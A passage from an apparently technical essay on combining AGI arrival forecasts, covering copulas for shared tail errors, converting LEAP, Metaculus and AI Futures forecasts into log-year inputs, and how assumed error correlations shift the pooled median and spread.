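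For AGI, the two tails correspond to different shared mistakes. If progress stalls for a reason that nobody has modeled, all the sources' forecasts could be decades too early. If AI systems speed up AI research more than anyone expects, they could all be far too late. In either case, the common cause matters most when the errors are largest. A decision maker who expects this pattern needs a copula with dependence in the corresponding tail.

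Clayton's copula has it on one side only:

$$C(u,v) = \left(u^{-\kappa}+v^{-\kappa}-1\right)^{-1/\kappa}$$

Here κ is positive, Kendall's τ is κ/(κ + 2), and the dependence in the lower tail is 2^(−1/κ). Because errors are estimate minus truth, the lower tail contains the forecasts that were too early. The next table gives the chance that B's error is in its extreme 5% or 1% when A's is, with a concordance probability of 0.75 in every row except the first:

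| Copula | Too early, 5% | Too early, 1% | Too late, 5% | Too late, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Frank | 22% | 5% | 22% | 5% |
| Gaussian | 40% | 27% | 40% | 27% |
| Clayton | 71% | 71% | 14% | 3% |

The Frank and Gaussian copulas both have zero tail dependence, but the Gaussian copula's dependence falls so slowly toward the tails that the two differ a lot at any level a planner would care about. Mitchell also considers a Student's t copula, which has dependence in both tails even when the correlation is zero.

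Applied to sources A and B, again with a concordance probability of 0.75, the copulas give:

| Copula | Median (years) | Quartiles (years) | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 13 | 6.9 and 27 | 14% | 12% |
| Gaussian | 13 | 7.3 and 27 | 12% | 13% |
| Clayton, too early together | 13 | 7.3 and 31 | 11% | 16% |
| Clayton, too late together | 16 | 9.5 and 30 | 4% | 12% |

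In the third row, allowing for a shared "too early" mistake makes a very late arrival more likely, as one might expect. In the last row, allowing for a shared "too late" mistake makes arrival within five years less likely, at 4%, even though both sources would have been too late in that case. This is because a copula that ties the sources together in that tail gives more weight to dates that fall at similar percentiles of both forecasts, and A gives 25% to arrival within five years while B gives only 6%. Tail dependence therefore makes an extreme date more plausible only if the sources roughly agree about how extreme it is.

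### Mitchell's pool for inflation forecasts

Mitchell developed the same idea for economics, where forecasters publish whole densities and the outcomes soon become known. His copula opinion pool multiplies the forecasters' densities by a copula of their percentiles, which he estimates from past forecasts instead of relying on judgment. He derives the pool as the special case of Morris's scheme in which each forecaster is calibrated. In the general case, a joint recalibration function corrects for each forecaster's miscalibration as well as the dependence between forecasters, but he found this practical only with very large samples.

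In 1,000 simulated histories, he combined forecasts from two forecasters whose errors had a correlation of 0.67. A statistical test detected a difference between the combined forecast and the true distribution in 3 to 12% of cases with the copula pools, compared with about half of cases with the linear and logarithmic pools.

Mitchell then combined the Bank of England's inflation forecasts with a simple forecast based on average inflation. For forecasts about a year ahead, a version of the Joe–Clayton copula, which has a separate parameter for each tail, scored best. The estimated tail dependence was 0.76 in one tail and 0.15 in the other, because both forecasts had large errors in the same direction during the recession of 2008–09. For the longest horizons, no combination did better than the simple forecast alone. He estimated the copulas from the same quarters he used to score them, which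 favors the more flexible ones.

This is probably the best illustration of a shared tail, but he needed about seventy quarters of outcomes to estimate it, and one recession accounts for much of the asymmetry. For AGI, the decision maker has to choose the tail by judgment.

### F or 1 − F

Mitchell's final formula uses Fᵢ(θ) inside the copula, where Jouini and Clemen use 1 − Fᵢ(θ). Save also arrives at Fᵢ(θ) and suspects that Jouini and Clemen's derivation is inconsistent. He measures each error as the truth minus the median, and applying Sklar's theorem to these errors gives the percentile Fᵢ(θ). The theorem gives 1 − Fᵢ(θ) when applied to the medians themselves, which Save thinks Jouini and Clemen did while describing the copula as one for errors.

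The two versions agree once the sign convention for errors is specified. If errors are measured as estimate minus truth, a larger median means a larger error, so the medians and the errors have the same copula and 1 − Fᵢ(θ) is correct, while the opposite sign requires Fᵢ(θ). A decision maker can use either convention, as long as she chose the copula for errors measured that way.

The choice makes no difference for many copulas. The Gaussian copula stays the same when every percentile u becomes 1 − u, and so does Frank's copula for two sources. Clayton's copula changes, so using the wrong version would swap the two Clayton rows in the last table and change the chance of AGI within five years from 11% to 4%, or from 4% to 11%.

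Frank's copula also loses its symmetry when there are more than two sources. For three strongly dependent sources, its density where all percentiles are 1 is almost twice its density where all are 0, and for five sources it is up to 24 times as high. In the 1 − F version, the density is higher at the extreme where every source is too late. Someone who chose Frank's copula because it seemed neutral between early and late errors would therefore unintentionally favor one side.

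### One source can veto a date

All these models multiply the sources' densities, so one source can rule out a date by giving it zero density, a weakness they share with the logarithmic pool. Kallen and Cooke compare the result to a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to low values and insensitive to high ones, and report that Jouini and Clemen themselves advised great care with the tails.

A small nonzero density can also do this. Suppose one of five sources gives AGI in 2060 a thousandth of the density that the other four do. The product is then a thousand times smaller than it would be if that source agreed with the others. In an equally weighted linear pool, the same disagreement would lower the density at that date by only about a fifth.

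The tail that causes the veto may not be the source's own opinion. Most AGI forecasters publish a median and perhaps two quartiles, and someone else has to fill in the rest of the distribution. For example, an insider might give a median of 5 years and quartiles of 3.6 and 7.0 years. In log years, a normal curve and a Student's t curve with three degrees of freedom both fit these figures, but at 40 years the t curve's density is 84 times the normal curve's. The insider may never have thought about a 40-year wait, yet the choice of curve could determine whether the combined forecast gives a wait that long non-negligible probability.

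One remedy is to mix each source's curve with a much wider one before multiplying. If the decision maker thinks there is a 5% chance that the insider's whole forecast is wrong, she could spread that 5% evenly in log years between 1 and 1,000 years. This raises the normal curve's density at 40 years about fiftyfold and barely changes it near the median. The 5% is another judgment she cannot check, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the insider's thin tail is exactly right.

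## Turning AGI forecasts into inputs for the models

Each of these models needs a central estimate from every source and some idea of that estimate's likely error. Published AGI forecasts rarely provide both, and some give only a year. They also concern different events and date from different months.

### Forecasts available in December 2026

The most precisely worded survey forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts gave the 2050 median. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the panel's eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and 264 of the responding experts and superforecasters had also completed the first wave in 2025. Besides the cost limit and the majority agreement, the panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation.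 A footnote to the announcement gives a higher standard, top human performance, so even this definition is not entirely settled.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest edition of an older survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. They answered in 2024, more than a year before LEAP's eighth wave, so LEAP is the better guide to what researchers think now.

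The Metaculus AGI estimate that 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026 drew on nearly 2,000 forecasts. Its quartile and median were each two years later than a year before. The median has since moved earlier, to April 2030.

Insiders publish fewer forecasts that a model can use. In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which includes former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 35 to 65% chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028. The middle of that range puts their median at the start of 2028. In January 2025, the leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI in two to five years, without clearly defining it. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"; Lee, 2026) discusses an outsider's forecast with the same fault. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published on 8 October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027"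 and does not define AGI.

| Source | Forecast made | Event | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | Distribution, given arrival before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | – | 2047 | – | Median, given arrival before 2100 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four-part test | 2029 | 2033 | – | Points on a distribution |
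| Metaculus | Late 2026 | Same | – | April 2030 | – | Median of a distribution |
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | – | About January 2028 | – | Probability for one date |
| Company leaders | January 2025 | Undefined | 2026 | 2027–2030 | – | Range of dates |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | Undefined | – | 2027 | – | Single date |

### Moving every forecast to one event

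The decision maker has to pick one event and adjust the other forecasts to fit it. LEAP's test is a sensible choice because it is the most specific.

For two reasons, the AI Futures forecast is too early for that test. It concerns what AI will be able to do, whereas LEAP requires a product on sale that most of the panel recognizes as AGI. It also appears to assume that nothing slows AI progress, since the group announced in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates would from then on be conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown, for instance. Adding a year for both differences moves the median to January 2029. The year is a guess, but adding years makes more sense here than multiplying the wait, because selling a product and persuading a panel probably take about as long in 2028 as in 2050. On the log scale, the extra year adds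 0.66 to the AI Futures wait but would add only 0.05 to a 20-year wait.

Forecasts of several milestones by the same person can help with such adjustments. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that AI would beat the top human expert in every domain by then. If both her distributions are log-normal with a standard deviation of 1.0 in log years, their medians are 0.36 log years apart, so the median wait for expert-beating AI is about 1.4 times as long. This estimate is rough because it relies on two small probabilities and an assumed spread, but it avoids confusing differences between milestones with differences between forecasters.

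The direction of the adjustment is unclear for Metaculus. 80,000 Hours considers the test too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, and robotics lags behind other AI. It also considers the test too lenient because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insight. When the decision maker cannot tell which way a definition biases the estimate, she should leave the estimate unchanged and increase its error variance.

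An older AI Impacts survey suggests how much she might have to add. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The gap is hard to explain, since occupations are made of tasks. From December 2026, the two waits are about 21 and 90 years, a difference of 1.5 in log years. If both wordings measure the same thing equally well, each answer is about 0.74 from the midpoint, and the wording alone contributes a variance of 0.54, which asking more people would not reduce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known biases of expert surveys, along with the risk that researchers who are optimistic about their field are overrepresented.

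That is probably an extreme case. For Metaculus, an added standard deviation of 0.3 log years allows the two tests to differ by about a third in either direction. The AI Futures forecast needs a larger one, perhaps 0.5, because the adjustment of one year could easily have been zero or three.

Even figures from the same panel may not be comparable. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert in the first wave gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The median answers in wave 8 imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A few high probabilities can raise an average well above the median, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but one reader argued that the post had misreported the answers. The decision maker should read the questionnaire before entering a number from a summary.

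### Moving every forecast to one date

Measured from 1 December 2026, the experts' median is 23.6 years away and Metaculus's is 3.4 years away. Moving the reference date six months earlier would increase the log of the wait in years by 0.02 for the experts, 0.14 for Metaculus and 0.21 for AI Futures.

Forecasts that name only a year cause a similar problem when the year is close. "2027" might mean a wait of one month or thirteen, and those are 2.6 log years apart, more than the gap between Metaculus and LEAP's experts. So "AGI 2027" would be unusable even if its author defined AGI. For a distant year such as 2050, the wait might be 23.1 years or 24.1, a difference that hardly matters, so it is enough to use the middle of the year.

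Older forecasts also contain dates that have passed without AGI. If F is a source's original cumulative distribution and t₀ is the reference date, the decision maker should replace it with

$$P(T\le t \mid T>t_0) = \frac{F(t)-F(t_0)}{1-F(t_0)}$$

Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast shows the effect. Epoch AI lists it as a 10% chance of AGI by 2024, 28% by 2030, 50% by 2043 and 60% by 2050. Linear interpolation puts about 19% of the probability before December 2026. Removing that share and rescaling the rest moves the median from 2043 to about 2049. But between October 2022 and late 2026, the Metaculus median moved the other way, from 2039 to 2030. Rescaling accounts only for the fact that AGI has not arrived yet, and not for anything else the forecasters would have learned since. It is usually better to leave out such an old forecast than to adjust it.

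The company leaders' range is even less suitable as an input. Two to five years from January 2025 was originally 0.9 log years wide. From December 2026, the same dates are one month and 37 months away, which makes the range 3.6 log years wide. The leaders' record also suggests that their forecasts need correcting. Todd found that over the last 18 months, events they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. If the same ratio held for AGI, two to five years would become two to fifteen, or 2027 to 2040. Because the range also lacks a definition of AGI, it is too vague to enter into the models.

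A single forecast date that has already passed has no logarithm. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed. A missed prediction can still help the decision maker judge how far off its author tends to be. The site had settled only five forecasts by September 2026, one of which came true, and it looks for the loudest predictions, so its score is a poor estimate of insiders' general reliability.

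### Fitting a curve to the published points

A log-normal distribution has two parameters, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the log wait. With a median and quartiles, measured in years from the reference date, they are

$$\mu = \ln t_{50}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln t_{75}-\ln t_{25}}{1.349}$$

because the quartiles of a normal distribution are 1.349 standard deviations apart. The LEAP experts' quartiles are 12.6 and 38.6 years away, so σ is 0.83. The fit is not exact, since the fitted quartiles fall in 2040 and 2068 instead of 2039 and 2065.

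Most of that mismatch comes from the cut-off at 2100. Multiplying by the experts' 80% chance of arrival by then gives overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. A log-normal with a median of 30 years and a standard deviation of 1.02 comes within one percentage point of all four, which is a close fit for medians taken across many people. Because the fitted curve puts no probability on "never", its fit shows that the experts' remaining 20% could consist entirely of arrival after 2100. It could also consist entirely of "never", and their answers do not show which.

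The decision maker can combine the sources' dates on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100, and keep a separate probability that it does, perhaps LEAP's 80%. This condition barely changes forecasts with early dates. For example, a log-normal with a median of 3.4 years and a standard deviation of 1.2 log years has less than 1% of its probability after 2100. If she instead combines distributions over all dates, the experts' central estimate becomes 30 years, which is 0.24 log years later than the conditional estimate.

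Not every source gives quartiles. For any two points, where the source gives arrival within t₁ and t₂ years probabilities of p₁ and p₂,

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln t_2-\ln t_1}{\Phi^{-1}(p_2)-\Phi^{-1}(p_1)}, \qquad \mu = \ln t_1-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$$

In the Q2.5 update, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an "Automated Coder" by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An Automated Coder is an AI capable enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Fitting a distribution to his two probabilities gives a median of 2.0 years and a standard deviation of 1.6. The group's model had given him about 70% and 90%, which he thought too confident. Those figures would have implied a median of 1.6 years and a standard deviation of 1.3. A forecaster might easily make a ten-point adjustment by feel, yet it changes both inputs noticeably.

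The lower quartile and median of the February Metaculus forecast imply a standard deviation of about 1.2, measured from the month of the forecast. This assumes that the late side of the distribution is as wide as the early side.

A fitted curve can also be badly wrong outside the points that determine it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution, another two-parameter curve for positive quantities, to only the last two figures, and the resulting curve implied a 24% chance by 2030. Epoch AI warned that its extrapolations would miss some of what forecasters believe. A decision maker who fits her own curves should compare them with every figure the forecaster published.

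### Stated spread, disagreement and error

The fitted 0.83 measures how unsure a typical LEAP expert claims to be about the date of AGI. The error standard deviation in the normal model should measure how far the panel's median is likely to be from the true date. The two agree only if the panel is calibrated, so using 0.83 as the experts' error standard deviation would assume that it is.

A near-term forecast by the experts gives reason to doubt their confidence about AGI. In wave 8 they also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 80% success. They expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. One benchmark is weak evidence about AGI, but experts whose forecast for eight months ahead was nearly reached so soon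 may also be too sure of one for 24 years ahead.

Disagreement between respondents is also a poor estimate of error variance, because it leaves out any error they share. The 2026 review of forecasting methods cites a 2025 LEAP question on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it 81%, and another quarter gave it only 30%. Such disagreement affects how precisely the survey measures its own respondents' opinion, which is seldom the main worry. Suppose 200 experts have individual medians that vary with a standard deviation of 0.9 log years. If their errors were independent apart from one they all share, this variation would move the panel's median by only about 0.08 log years. The shared error could be ten times as large without adding to their disagreement, so even a panel in full agreement could be decades out.

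Some published curves combine each expert's stated uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that AI Impacts fits a continuous distribution to each response and then aggregates the distributions. If each expert's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.83 and the experts' medians have a standard deviation of 0.9, a plain average of the distributions has a standard deviation of 1.22. LEAP's published quartiles are medians of the experts' answers, so they would show a much narrower spread for the same panel. Neither spread measures the error of the panel's median.

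The decision maker can get a rough lower bound on a source's error from its revisions. In 2020, the Metaculus median for AGI was 50 years away, or about 2070. Counting from December 2026, that forecast and the present one give waits of about 43 and 3.4 years, which are 2.5 log years apart. At least one of them must therefore be wrong by 1.3 log years or more, whatever the true date. The earlier forecasters had less to go on, so this may overstate how far Metaculus could miss now, but the median has also moved by about 0.7 log years since February. AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts, first later and then earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and the group's 2026 updates moved the dates earlier.

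The spread of the estimates provides a further check on the size of their errors. On a common scale, the four usable estimates have a standard deviation of 1.24 log years around their average. If the sources had independent errors with equal variances, that would be a fair estimate of each source's error standard deviation. Positive correlation pulls estimates together, so the same spread would then imply a larger error standard deviation, about 1.75 at a correlation of 0.5. Four estimates are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that 0.83 is too small. A standard deviation of 1.2 for every source seems defensible, though it may well be too low. It implies that about one source in three misses the true wait by more than a factor of 3.3.

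### What public trackers do

Public trackers skip most of these steps. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists the Metaculus forecast with a credibility rating of 3 out of 5, which every Metaculus page inherits from the platform. The rating measures quality, not how much Metaculus forecasters borrow from other sources. AI Forecast Ledger grades predictions one at a time, and Lee presents three groups' forecasts side by side without combining them.

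The AI Futures website combines its own forecasts. It dates the Automated Coder by extrapolating from coding speed-ups, company revenue and METR's time horizon, then takes a weighted mixture of the three results, which is a linear pool. Kokotajlo found it striking that the methods gave nearly the same answer "independently", and became slightly more confident as a result. But he had supplied the parameters for all three, and the authors concede that they might have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views. They also defer to one another on some parameters. It therefore seems safer to treat the group as one source than as three people with three methods each.

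Epoch AI's 2023 review goes furthest in combining forecasts from surveys, a forecasting platform and individuals. It advises taking the results "with an extra pinch of salt" because the forecasts use different definitions, which it does not try to align. Neither Epoch AI's averages nor the AI Futures mixture has a term for dependence between the forecasts.

### The inputs

The table below gives each source's central estimate, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The error variance is 1.2² plus the square of the error added by the source's definition of AGI. For AI Futures, this is 1.2² + 0.5² = 1.69, a standard deviation of 1.30. The stated spread for AI Futures comes from Halstead's forecast of the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, and the one for Metaculus comes from February. Both are included only for comparison.

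None of the estimates includes a correction for bias, because Todd's 18 months of scores are too short a record to estimate one. The correlations therefore have to account for any shared tendency to forecast AGI too late or too early.

| Source | Median wait from 1 December 2026 (years) | Central estimate (log years) | Stated standard deviation | Added for definition | Assumed error standard deviation |
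|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 23.6 | 3.16 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.20 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 20.6 | 3.02 | – | 0 | 1.20 |
| Metaculus | 3.4 | 1.22 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.24 |
| AI Futures authors | 2.1 | 0.73 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.30 |

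## How assumed correlations change the combined AGI median and spread

The diagonal of Σ contains the assumed error variances of the four AGI forecasts. The decision maker must also set six covariances, one for each pair of sources, and she has no past errors from which to estimate them. She could judge each correlation directly, or she could list the mistakes that might affect several sources at once, judge how large each one could be, and calculate the correlations from those judgments. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, describe the second approach as adding auxiliary variables whose uncertainty is easier to judge, ideally independent of each other.

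### Common, cluster and own errors

A simple model of this kind splits each source's error into three independent parts:

$$e_i = c + k_{g(i)} + u_i$$

The common error c affects every source equally. The cluster error k affects only the sources in one group, g(i), and the own error u affects one source. If their variances are γ², κ² and ωᵢ², the entries of Σ are

$$\Sigma_{ii} = \gamma^2+\kappa^2+\omega_i^2, \qquad \Sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases}\gamma^2+\kappa^2 & \text{same cluster}\\ \gamma^2 & \text{different clusters}\end{cases}$$

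For example, if the common, cluster and individual errors have variances of 0.36, 0.72 and 0.36, the total variance is 1.44 and the standard deviation is 1.2 log years. The correlation is then 0.75 within a cluster and 0.25 between clusters. The common error has a standard deviation of 0.6, so a common error of that size would make every forecast wait too long or too short by a factor of about 1.8. A decision maker can judge whether that factor is plausible more easily than whether a correlation of 0.25 is.

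*Forecast combinations* (2022) lists shared data, overlapping information, similar models and common training processes as reasons why forecasts go wrong together. AGI forecasters all see the same public evidence, such as new models and benchmark results. 80,000 Hours found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years. This suggests they were responding to the same news, and they will all be wrong in the same direction if that news is misleading.

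Survey respondents mostly rely on public evidence, so their errors should correlate with insiders' errors mainly through the common error. LEAP's experts and superforecasters are much more closely linked to each other. They answered the same questions in the same weeks, and often gave almost the same answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to the most important technology of a century, such as electricity, and superforecasters gave 34%. For a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, the figures were 24% and 23%. This agreement doesn't prove that their errors are correlated, because two accurate groups would also agree. But both groups probably underestimated METR's time horizon for the end of 2026. Superforecasters gave 3.5 hours, almost the same as the experts, and a model had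 nearly matched both figures by May.

Insiders have other reasons to err together. Employees of a leading AI company may see unpublished results that look more impressive than they turn out to be, and may own shares that are worth more if AGI is near. Neither factor would affect an academic survey much. Metaculus forecasts are linked to those of the AI Futures authors because Metaculus forecasters can read the authors' posts, one of which is cited on the Metaculus AGI page.

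A forecasting platform's users can also draw on both a survey and a group of insiders. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who see some of each other's forecasts before they report to the decision maker. Suppose the survey, the platform and the insiders start with independent, equally accurate estimates, and the platform then publishes the average of all three. Its error now has a correlation of 0.58 with each of the other two, whose errors remain uncorrelated with each other. The platform's forecast is also the best estimate available, so the decision maker should give it all the weight. If the survey, platform and insiders published medians of 24, 7 and 4 years, she should answer 7 years. Averaging the three again on a log scale would give 8.8 years, because it would count the survey and the insiders twice.

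One set of clusters cannot represent a platform like this, but she can add one error term that the platform shares with the survey and another that it shares with the insiders. Reading other forecasts can also make a source more accurate, so if she raises a platform's correlations because its forecasters read other forecasts, she should consider reducing its error variance too.

### Judging a correlation directly

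A decision maker who has no track record for her sources can also use direct judgments to express what she knows about them. Clemen and Winkler (1993) developed a Bayesian framework for this in *Aggregating point estimates* and applied it to the health risks of ozone.

The simplest way to elicit a correlation is to ask someone for it directly. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of eliciting dependence in two experiments and found this one the most accurate. People also found it easier than the alternatives, and it rarely produced mathematically inconsistent answers. According to Werner and colleagues, the least accurate of the six was asking for the probability that two quantities would both be low.

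Even direct estimates can be far off. In an earlier pilot study by Clemen and Reilly, 58 business students estimated correlations between the monthly returns of stocks and stock indices, with an average error of 0.24. The students also underestimated the high correlations. Their average estimate was 0.81 for a pair with a true correlation of 0.95, and 0.62 for a pair with a true correlation of 0.74. If people judge AGI forecasters in the same way, they will probably set the correlations within a cluster too low.

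Other evidence is mixed. Fourteen experts on air pollution in Alabama did better with direct estimates on one measure and with conditional probabilities on another. Werner and colleagues cite Gokhale and Press (1982) as finding that trained statisticians struggle to estimate a correlation from a scatterplot, while Clemen and Reilly cite it as evidence that they can do so reasonably well. Most tests used simple pairs of variables, such as height and weight, for which participants had some experience and researchers had data. Judging the correlation between errors in two AGI forecasts is harder, so an error of 0.24 may be optimistic.

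Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging improved correlation estimates, and that adding experts usually helped much more than having one expert use several methods. Averaging only the people who did best individually helped most, but for AGI nobody can tell who those people would be.

Correlations from other fields offer a rough check on the values assumed for AGI forecasts. Kallen and Cooke found an average correlation of 0.55 among nuclear safety experts and 0.32 among five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents. These are correlations between the signs of the experts' errors. If the errors were normal and each expert was equally likely to be too high or too low, the correlations between the errors themselves would be about 0.76 and 0.48. Assumed AGI correlations between 0.25 and 0.75 are therefore not extreme.

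The correlations also have to be possible together. Σ must be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the errors has a negative variance. Suppose a decision maker judges that a platform's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with a survey's and 0.8 with the insiders', but that the survey and insiders have a correlation of only 0.2. Each figure looks reasonable. But if each error has a variance of 1, the survey's error plus the insiders' error minus 1.6 times the platform's error would have a variance of

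$$1+1+1.6^2+2(0.2)-2(1.6)(0.8+0.8) = -0.16$$

which is impossible. Given the two correlations of 0.8, the third must be at least 0.28. At exactly 0.28, one weighted sum has zero variance, so Σ has no inverse and the normal model breaks down. Slightly above it, the model works but can give deceptively narrow results.

When Clemen and Reilly tested a model by leaving each of its four correlations unchanged, raising it by 0.25 or lowering it by 0.25, five of the 81 resulting matrices were invalid. A matrix built from common, cluster and own errors is always valid, because the variance of any weighted sum is a sum of squares multiplied by variances, so it can't be negative. Werner and colleagues note that averaging several people's valid correlation matrices also gives a valid one.

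### An error common to every source

A common error has the same effect as a bias that every source shares: it widens the posterior and leaves the weights unchanged. To prove this, write S for the covariance matrix without the common error, so that

$$\Sigma = S + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}'$$

For any weights w that add up to one, the combined estimate has an error variance of

$$w'\Sigma w = w'Sw + \gamma^2\,(w'\mathbf{1})^2 = w'Sw + \gamma^2$$

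The last term is the same for all such weights, so the weights that minimize w′Sw also minimize w′Σw. With a flat prior, the combined median therefore stays the same.

So if the decision maker becomes more worried that everybody is making the same mistake, she should widen her distribution without moving its median. The median can move away from the simple average in log years only if the sources differ in their variances or in their correlations with one another. Similarly, a larger shared error within a cluster reduces the cluster's total weight but doesn't change how that weight is divided among its members, provided that they all have the same covariance with any given source outside the cluster.

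The proof assumes that the common error is added to the errors already in S. If the decision maker raises the correlations without changing the variances, she instead moves variance from each source's own error to the common error. This can change the weights when the sources' own errors differ in size. Giving every pair of sources the same correlation can also change the weights when the variances differ, because the common error then has a larger effect on sources with larger errors.

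With an informative prior, a common error moves the median toward the prior. In the normal model, the prior's share of the weight is v/(τ² + v), where τ² is the prior's variance and v is the posterior variance under a flat prior. A common error raises v and so raises that share. This shift makes sense if the prior comes from evidence that the shared mistake could not have affected. If whatever misled the sources also misled the decision maker, she should add the common error to her own row and column of Σ. The proof then applies to her opinion too, and the common error no longer moves the median.

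### Three sources

Suppose a survey gives a median of 24 years until AGI, a platform gives 7 and a group of insiders gives 4. The survey figure is close to LEAP's median, the platform figure is close to Metaculus's February median, and the insider figure is illustrative. Suppose also that each source's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 log years. In the last column of the table, the flat prior is replaced by one with a median of 30 years and a standard deviation of 1.0 log years.

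| Assumed correlations | Survey weight | Platform weight | Insider weight | Median (years) | 90% interval (years) | Median with the 30-year prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 8.8 | 4.1 to 18.7 | 10.9 |
| All 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 8.8 | 2.8 to 27 | 13.0 |
| Platform and insiders 0.8, survey 0.2 with each | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 10.7 | 4.0 to 29 | 14.1 |

The median in the first two rows is the cube root of 24 × 7 × 4. With independent errors, the variance is 0.64/3 = 0.213, and at a correlation of 0.6 it rises to 0.64 × (1 + 2 × 0.6)/3 = 0.469. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median in log years, which is a factor of 2.1 in each direction under independence and 3.1 at a correlation of 0.6.

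The weights in the last row are 7/15 for the survey and 4/15 each for the platform and the insiders. At the right weights, every source's error must have the same covariance with the combined error. For the survey, this covariance is 0.64 × (7/15 + 0.2 × 8/15) = 0.367. For the platform and the insiders, it is 0.64 × (0.2 × 7/15 + 1.8 × 4/15) = 0.367. This shared covariance is also the posterior variance.

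The median moves later in the last row because the platform and the insiders count as little more than one source, so their combined weight falls from two thirds to just over half. If the survey and the platform had been the closely correlated pair instead, the insiders would have received the 7/15 weight and the median would have been 7.5 years.

With the informative prior, the assumed correlation changes the median even when it is the same for every pair of sources. The prior's weight rises from 0.18 in the first row to 0.32 in the second, which raises the median from 10.9 to 13.0 years, although the sources and their relative weights are the same in both rows.

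Under a flat prior, an error shared by all sources can still move the median if it shifts some sources more than others in log years. For example, building enough power stations might take longer than anyone expected and delay AGI by ten years. The survey's wait would then rise from 24 to 34 years, a shift of 0.35 log years, while the insiders' wait would rise from 4 to 14 years, a shift of 1.25. We can roughly model this delay as a shared normal error with standard deviations of 0.35, 0.89 and 1.25 for the three sources, added to independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.8. The weights are then 0.71, 0.29 and 0.00, and the median is 17 years.

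The form of the shared error may be the most important choice in the error model. If the main risk is that everyone has misjudged the pace of progress by the same factor, the median should stay at 8.8 years. If the main risk is a fixed delay or head start in calendar years, short forecasts are much more vulnerable and should get less weight. Both risks seem real for AGI, so a decision maker who includes only a common factor may give the insiders too much weight.

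### The four AGI forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a combination of AGI forecasts that uses Morris's scheme, the normal model or a copula. The published combinations, such as Epoch AI's, are pools. While adding a new forecast to Epoch AI's review, Atkinson fitted a gamma distribution to each forecast and took the geometric mean of the odds. This gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 and 59% by 2050, with a median of 2043.

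An unweighted geometric mean of odds is a special case of the log-odds model in which the prior odds are even, the sources are equally accurate, and every pair of sources has a correlation of 1. If the decision maker had five such forecasts but believed the correlation was 0.5, she would multiply the average log odds by 5/3, which would change Atkinson's 28% and 59% to 17% and 65%.

The next calculations use the four central estimates and error variances from the input table, again with a flat prior. The variance added for the definitions that Metaculus and AI Futures use always belongs to the own error. The matrices divide the remaining 1.44 as follows:

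- **Independent:** all of it is own error.
- **Common error:** half is common and half is own.
- **Two clusters:** 0.36 is common, 0.72 belongs to the cluster and 0.36 is own. LEAP's two groups form one cluster, and Metaculus and AI Futures form the other.
- **LEAP cluster only:** the same, except that Metaculus and AI Futures have separate cluster errors.
- **Metaculus–AI Futures cluster only:** the same, except that LEAP's two groups have separate cluster errors.
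- **Mostly shared:** 0.90 is common, 0.45 belongs to one of the two clusters and 0.09 is own.

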